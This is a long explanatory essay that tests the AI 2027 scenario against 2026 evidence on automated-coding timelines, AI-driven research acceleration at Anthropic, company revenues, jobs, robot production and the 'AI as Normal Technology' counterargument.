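| Counting the compute needed for experiments | about 1 year later |

The largest change was to the part of the model that titotal had run backwards. In the old version, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms improved twice as fast permanently. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so some of the extra effort only makes up for the growing difficulty. The old version also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to full automation, partly because of a bug in how it filled in the values between the present and the superhuman coder. The forecasters say these changes affected their views more than new evidence about AI did.

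The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential, but when he switched to an exponential and kept his other assumptions, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

Choosing the required horizon was just as difficult. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AI would need 100 years. The gap is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he later cut his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach the lower requirement about six months sooner. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time,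 from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), and moved their forecasts earlier.

### Revenue and coding uplift

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added that people who disagreed about superexponential growth in time horizons could get vastly different dates.

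One of the new methods extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The forecasters project the index forward and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on factors besides AI capability, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters also expected growth to slow. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen about tenfold a year, but their median estimates of the current rate were between fivefold and sevenfold.

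They gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is software engineers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it. The simple version of this method extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. For example, an uplift of 1.5 means engineers work 50% faster, and doubling that benefit to 100% gives an uplift of 2.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

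Other inputs give quite different dates. The table's second row uses a 4x uplift from a survey of Anthropic's staff and a doubling time that the forecasters derived from the same surveys. The third row uses the lowest uplift that Kokotajlo thought plausible, and the last uses a higher requirement from the full AI Futures Model.

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Wait | Arrival |
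| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where plausible requirements can differ a thousandfold. However, the forecast depends heavily on how much AI helps now, and estimates of that differ.

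### Why estimates of uplift differ

METR has tried to measure uplift with controlled trials. A trial with early-2025 AI tools found that they made experienced developers 19% slower. A later study, reported in February 2026, found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. This problem will get worse as AI improves, since a trial needs people willing to do some of their work without it.

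Staff surveys give much higher figures. In April 2026, Anthropic employees reported an average coding uplift of 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened their estimate of the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's usual trend.

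Employees of an AI company may well exaggerate how much its product helps them. But Lifland and colleagues point out that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. If the true benefit was half of what employees reported both times, uplift rose from 1.125x to 2.5x, and uplift minus 1 still grew twelvefold. However, the estimate of current uplift would be wrong, and the forecast also depends on that. The bias could also have grown along with enthusiasm for coding agents.

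The figures also measure different things. METR's volunteers may have different tools from Anthropic's engineers and work on different projects. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, but that covered all labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's 2x was a judgment based on all this evidence. He chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

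METR has been looking for other methods. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' records of their work. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which every participant used AI. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up the same model-training program. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

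That is the gain from one model to the next, so it isn't comparable with a gain of 2x or 4x over working without AI. It also comes from a single task. But this design doesn't require anyone to give up AI, and repeating it with each new model could show how quickly uplift is growing. That would be better evidence about the doubling time than asking employees how much faster they feel.

### The forecasts that came out

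In the full model, the five-month doubling time gets shorter as AI takes over more coding tasks and speeds up research. The forecasters combined the model's three methods and then adjusted the result by judgment. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

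Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because his estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue produced nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before calculating the results. But he made all the choices himself, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate forecasters had reached it.

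Lifland set his own date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he still took seriously the possibility that full automation of coding was decades away.

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts again because of new evidence about the speed of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass human researchers during 2027, a milestone that comes after the Automated Coder in their model.

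## How automated research is expected to speed up AI progress

An Automated Coder, an AI that writes all of a company's code, would let the company's researchers test ideas sooner, but they would still have to choose the ideas, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results. How fast AI improves after that depends mostly on these three steps.

*AI 2027* combines all the steps in its progress multiplier for algorithms, which includes the hours that experiments spend running and so rises much more slowly than coding speed. It leaves out growth in compute. If algorithms contribute a share s of progress and the multiplier is m, then AI as a whole improves at

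(1 − s) + s × m

times its usual speed, as long as compute grows as before. The table applies the formula to the multipliers in the story, with algorithms contributing half of progress.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier | Overall speed of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x | 2.5x |
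| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10x | 5.5x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a Superhuman AI Researcher | 50x | 25.5x |

In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster, but overall progress is only two and a half times as fast as normal. Coding is no longer the bottleneck. Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, which is harder to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data. So OpenBrain has it practise on real research problems, with a thousand copies sharing a few hundred chips. Most of the acceleration comes later, as the AI's research taste surpasses the staff's.

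### Converting human years into months

Forecasters date the later milestones by estimating how long human researchers would take to get from one to the next without AI, then dividing by the multiplier. If people would need six years, a constant multiplier of 10 cuts the wait to 7.2 months. But the multiplier rises as the AI doing the research improves. If it climbs at a steady percentage rate from 10 to 50, its average is (50 − 10) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 10), or about 25, and the wait is just under three months.

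The six years are invented, but they are close to what the story implies. If the multiplier rises smoothly between the dates in the table, March to June produces the equivalent of about 1.6 years of unaided human research, and June to September about 6.2 years. Even if the multiplier then stays at 50, the last three months before superintelligence add another 12.5 years. The story therefore fits at least 20 years of human research on algorithms into nine months.

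These human-only times are guesses, since there is no data on how long people would take to invent superintelligence without AI, and they affect the forecast as much as the multipliers do. If people would need a century to get from Agent-4 to superintelligence, a multiplier of 50 would reduce that to two years, not three months.

Estimates of how long humans alone would take also have to account for diminishing returns. *AI 2027* gives the example of an AI with a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the AI would reach them after 18 to 37 days, and progress on that problem would level off.

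### Taste, experiments and training runs

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates how staff, AI and compute combine to produce research. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, while better research taste lets it learn more from each one. The time between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore depends on how good the AI's research taste is when it takes over coding, and how quickly that taste improves. The model defines the next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, as one whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

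Compute for experiments limits how much all this helps. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiment compute are equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute follows its usual trend, algorithms improve three times as fast with nine times as much labour, and ten times as fast with a hundred times as much. Even these estimates may be too high, because the formula lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. If some questions can only be answered by a large experiment, progress has a ceiling no matter how many AIs work on them.

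Research also gets harder as people or AIs use up the easier ideas. In the December 2025 model, the fastest takeoffs usually happen when research taste improves quickly enough to more than offset this. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of AI ability takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling also makes the AI 2.5 times as productive a researcher, the next doubling takes 80% as long. Six doublings, the first taking six months, then take 22 months in total. If each doubling makes the AI only 1.6 times as productive, the next takes 25% longer, and the same six take 68 months. A modest difference in how fast taste improves thus determines whether there is an intelligence explosion or a slowdown. In some of the project's simulations, the explosion stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more compute.

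A better training method doesn't improve a company's AI researchers until the company trains a model with it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain mostly avoids this delay by updating Agent-2's weights every day. The December 2025 model left the delay out, but in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the leading model's training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. For example, if every new generation needs a two-month training run before it can contribute, there can be at most six generations in a year, even if the research between them takes no time.

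With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out automation of chip design, factories and the rest of the economy, and because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute. So by the end of 2025 Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought a takeoff as fast as the one in that scenario had less than a one-in-three chance. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding, because so few people had studied takeoff.

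### Earlier models and the case for a slower takeoff

These simulations are based on Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023. Like Cotra in 2020, Davidson estimated the compute needed to train AGI by comparison with the human brain. The model divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks, and includes an estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do the first 20%. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up. Better software then raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. A small gap between the effective compute needed for 20% of tasks and for 100% therefore leads to a fast takeoff.

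According to the AI Futures Project, the original settings of Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040, but newer data on compute and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model by Epoch AI, works in much the same way and gives 2034. In later work for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden looked at whether AI could keep improving itself without more chips. They relied on trends in the falling amount of compute AI needs for the same performance, whereas the AI Futures Project relies on estimates of research taste and allows the supply of compute to grow. Both approaches must extrapolate from a period when people did most of the research.

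The main argument for a slower takeoff is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. To reach Agent-4's multiplier of 50, the work that AI can't speed up, including waiting for experiments, could take at most 2% of the original time.

In late 2026, AI was far from doing 98% of the research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described staff writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experiments had, because research has many potential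 bottlenecks and people still set its priorities.

The bottleneck is weaker than the simple arithmetic suggests for two reasons, though neither removes it. A company can move people from automated tasks to the remaining ones, so work that AI can't do can go faster than before. Better research taste can also produce the same knowledge from fewer experiments.

Another bottleneck comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model treats the step from there to AI that matches top experts in every field as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually reject this step because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research and that this data will be slow to collect. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".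 The need for outside data is a better objection to superintelligence in 2028 than to rapid acceleration inside AI companies, where the data on AI research already exist.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at how much AI is speeding up a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models.

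The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the models are nearing the top scores on many of the benchmarks.

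When models from all developers were included, the acceleration was only 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, the later rise would look steeper than it was.

Much of the argument about the graph concerns Claude Mythos, the larger type of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already offered some ordinary explanations for the jump in scores that came with it. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind, or it might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep doing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The catching-up explanation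 is harder to dismiss because it fits the lower figure for all developers.

If the only change was a single jump, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models' scores alone could fit that explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) But METR also had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, and those kept rising quickly. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that it also fits quite well with a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, which is still a substantial acceleration.

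METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused, since progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life".

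Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

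Anthropic's private estimate was similar to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic had reason to take a doubling seriously before METR finished its study. But the two estimates do not independently confirm each other, because METR used Anthropic's data.

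### How far ahead of AI 2027?

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives the same number, since growth at 1.9 times the old rate is a 90% increase, and 80% of that is 72%, or about 1.7x. Dividing the acceleration proportionally instead, as 1.9 to the power of 0.8, also gives about 1.7x.

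They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain reaches that level of AI-driven acceleration in about April 2027, so Anthropic would have reached it in November 2026. The formula at the start of this section gives a shorter lead. If half of progress comes from algorithms, an overall speed of 1.7x requires a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain has a multiplier of three in January 2027, so it would pass 2.4 around the turn of the year, a month or two after Anthropic.

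METR's uncertainty matters more than this difference. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the lowest figure that would not have surprised METR, then attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a speed of 1.24x. OpenBrain reaches that speed in early 2026, so Anthropic would be well behind the scenario. If the true figure is 3x, the same calculation gives 2.6x, slightly more than OpenBrain has in March 2027. Five months ahead is a reasonable, if debatable, central estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out that Anthropic is behind.

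Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup as large as 1.7x by November. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. Either the forecasters had underestimated how much AI helps with research or METR's estimate was too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that they had been wrong and moved their forecasts earlier, though they could not determine which part of the model had caused the error.

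### How much faster the researchers would have to be

To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers' work has to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, gives a very uncertain estimate of about ten. Since compute also contributes to progress, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Under the square-root formula, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace for several months takes a still larger speedup. A tenfold speedup is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This is more useful than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

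In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their own work about 12 times faster. Cotra warned that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and calculated that a sevenfold speedup of labour would produce an overall acceleration of about 1.6x. He then worked out that, under the assumptions of a model by Greenblatt, working seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people. This would mean that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers, or losing 91% of its experiment compute, to giving up its best AI, but Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

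OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or compute they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

The two figures don't measure the same thing. OpenAI's question compared new models with GPT-5.2, which was already helping researchers, so 1.3x leaves out their earlier gains from AI. OpenAI's researchers may also have less useful AI than Anthropic's. But it is harder to answer carelessly when asked what you would give up than when asked how many times faster you feel, and only a large correction would raise 1.3x to 7x or 10x.

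Tadepalli suggests that faster growth in experiment compute may explain the acceleration instead. METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training, but not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Anthropic also had good reason to buy more, because experiments are more valuable when researchers are more productive. If AI made them more productive, it would have indirectly caused part of the acceleration, but that part could not compound in the same way, because more experiments require more chips.

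Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence for the same view. Its newest models caught up on benchmarks, although Tadepalli had assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. But a company can close a gap in many ways, and DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind. The growth of Anthropic's experiment compute over the past year would be a much better test of how much its AI contributed, and Anthropic could supply that figure.

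## How fast AI spreads through the economy and the sciences

A company can use AI to speed up its own research without selling it. But AI will change the economy only if other organisations pay for it and change how they work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models for research and sells smaller versions later. Agent-1-mini comes out in late 2026 and Agent-3-mini in July 2027, each ten times cheaper than the full model.

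The July release, Agent-3-mini, has the larger effect. The model outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee, and its chapter is titled "The Cheap Remote Worker". Companies already exchange work with remote staff by email and chat, so an AI that can work this way could take over a job without new equipment and with little change to the jobs around it. In the story, hiring of new programmers nearly stops, and startups set out to replace almost every kind of office work.

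No such worker was on sale in early December 2026, and the models Epoch AI had tried fell short of its standard for an employee. But the scenario's date for one is still seven months away.

### Revenue and investment

The table compares some of the scenario's figures for 2026 with the latest real ones.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company's revenue for the whole year | $35 billion | about $35 billion from April to October alone (Anthropic) |
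| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, October 31) |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, November) |
| Power used by AI worldwide | 38 GW | about 30 GW (May) |
| Rise in the stock market during 2026 | 30% | about 11% (S&P 500, to November 11) |

Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its latest pace, so for a growing company it is higher than the year's actual revenue. The $81 billion comes from a regulatory filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Adding a twelfth of $81 billion for October brings the total since the start of April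 to about $35 billion. By the end of October, Anthropic had therefore probably passed OpenBrain's revenue for the whole year, even without counting January to March.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). But Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

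OpenAI's revenue growth stalled suddenly, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Annualized revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, but at the end of November it was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, and customers who had not increased their spending. The $50 billion is partly a projection, because OpenAI adds its subscription income to an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year.

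The scenario did worse on valuations. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found the same pattern a year earlier, when OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and its valuation was behind. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth about 45 times its annualized revenue in 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at about 19 times when it sold shares to the public in November. They expected the company to grow, but apparently not to automate most of the economy soon.

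*AI 2027* puts the world's AI capital in 2026 at $1 trillion, meaning the cost of owning all the AI computing hardware in use. Published figures for capital spending measure something slightly different, but they allow a rough comparison. *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor memo from Tomales Bay Capital, estimates that four of the largest technology companies would spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Their spending over the two years would total roughly $1.1 trillion. That total includes some unfinished data centres and ordinary computing, but it also leaves out every other buyer, so $1 trillion is at least roughly the right size.

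The power forecast looks a little high. The memo attributes an estimate of 30 GW for AI data centres to Epoch AI, and growth of about 50% a year would raise that to 38 GW by the end of December. However, *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will use 33 GW in the United States alone. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) expects demand from all American data centres to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Steady growth between those figures gives about 45 GW in 2026, and AI would have to account for nearly three-quarters of that to reach 33 GW.

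OpenBrain itself uses 6 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, a constant growth rate would take OpenAI to just under 5 GW at the end of 2026.

Companies have also committed to much more spending. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and the company expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which is more than its annualized revenue in October. The commitments show that Anthropic expects much more demand, but that expectation could be wrong.

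The scenario's prediction that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026 was probably wrong. The S&P 500 index of large American companies started the year at about 6,850 and stood at about 7,630 on November 11, so it would have had to rise by another sixth in seven weeks to match the prediction.

### Jobs

In *AI 2027*, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The scenario therefore predicts that beginners in occupations exposed to AI will struggle before any large fall in employment.

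The studies published in 2026 mostly fit this. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Companies that stop hiring beginners but keep their existing staff would produce this pattern.

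It is less clear that AI is the cause. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A general slowdown in hiring would hurt young people in every occupation, since they are the ones seeking a first job. That alone would not explain why exposed jobs did worse in the American and French data, but those jobs may differ in other ways. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

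The scenario's later predictions will be easier to test. In the scenario, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in twelve months, and economists still disagree about AI's effects. If a fifth of all jobs in 2024 were remote, AI would be doing the equivalent of 5% of all 2024 jobs, so most of the people it replaced must have found other work or left the labour force. The unemployment rate would therefore be a poor test of the scenario. Payroll data for particular occupations and surveys of what companies use AI for would be much more informative.

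### The robot economy

To do physical work such as building houses or digging mines, AI needs machines, and factories to make them. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 and waive most regulations there so that AI can plan and direct new factories. People do much of the early construction. The AI monitors them through cameras and sends instructions to their phones and augmented-reality glasses on exactly where to install each part.

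In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts making robots by converting car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so the scenario estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. In the slowdown ending, forecasts made in February 2028 put production at a million robots a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, production reaches that rate by the end of 2028. "Robot" here includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids.

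Most of the new capacity in the race ending goes into building more capacity. The authors estimate that such an economy would double in size in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can buy materials and equipment from the human economy. They give several comparisons:

| Comparison | Time to double |
| --- | --- |
| The world economy today | about 20 years |
| The fastest-growing countries, such as China | sometimes less than 10 years |
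| A car factory, counting the time to make its own weight in cars | less than a year |
| Plants and insects | sometimes weeks |
| Bacteria | hours |

The estimate of about a year rests mainly on the car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The estimate of the building's weight is based on the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh about 590,000 tons, so it makes its own weight in cars in under five months.

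But a car factory assembles parts from steelworks, chip plants and thousands of other suppliers, and a self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce all of those too. If the whole supply chain weighed ten times as much as the final factory, it would take about four years to produce its own weight. A ton of cars is also much easier to make than a ton of chip-making equipment. The authors' one-year estimate is therefore closer to an optimistic case than a middle estimate, unless the AI finds much better ways to manufacture things. They think it would, and they give the biological examples to show that physics allows far shorter doubling times. Those examples don't show how long anyone, including a superintelligence, would take to build machines that reproduce like insects.

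The authors acknowledge that nobody has converted factories this quickly. Their precedent is the Second World War, when American car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft, and they assume that a million superintelligences could do it about five times faster. They also cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said that Elon Musk had built a huge data centre in a tenth of the usual time. They take this claim with "a massive grain of salt" and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

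Tesla provided a small real example in 2026. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with help from the AI model Claude, the company stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in early May and planned to start making humanoid robots there in late July or August. Musk called the four-month conversion "an insanely fast speed" but would not commit to a production volume. A company can evidently plan to clear a car line in months, but this example doesn't show how many working robots the new line can make.

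About half a million industrial robots, or slightly more, are installed each year, according to Mauldin Economics, which publishes investment newsletters. The million a month in *AI 2027* would be more than 20 times as many, although the scenario counts more kinds of machine. Bank of America expects a much slower spread, with more people owning a humanoid robot than a car by 2060 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). The scenario is faster mainly because it has superintelligences designing the robots and running the factories from 2028.

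### AI as a normal technology

The best-known opposing account, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society but expect this to happen gradually. They also reject the idea of AI as "a separate species" that could become superintelligent and act on its own.

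The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating four steps that a scenario can easily treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the steps with software: language models, then AI code editors, then individuals making simple apps for themselves, and finally a world of highly personalised software. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is a product, but the legal profession changes only when many firms adopt the tool.

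Putting a new technology to use usually takes longer than inventing it. Factory owners needed decades to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Suppose inventing a technology takes one year, turning it into products takes two, and adoption and reorganisation take fifteen. Making invention ten times faster would shorten the whole process from 18 years to about 17. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its abilities in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also think benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects, because an exam doesn't test most of what a lawyer or doctor does.

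*AI 2027* answers the essay only implicitly. AI research needs almost no diffusion, because a company that invents a better model can use it in its own research the same day. The intelligence explosion can therefore happen while the rest of the economy has barely changed. Afterwards, AI handles adoption itself by redesigning factories, training workers and calling suppliers, while governments waive rules because they fear falling behind a rival. Some delays remain. In the race ending, new medicines still move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

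The first part of this answer is strong, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up supports it. The second part holds only if superintelligence arrives. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide, because people had to reorganise factories to use electric motors, whereas a superintelligence could do the reorganising itself. Without superintelligence, people will have to do that work, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that it will take a long time.

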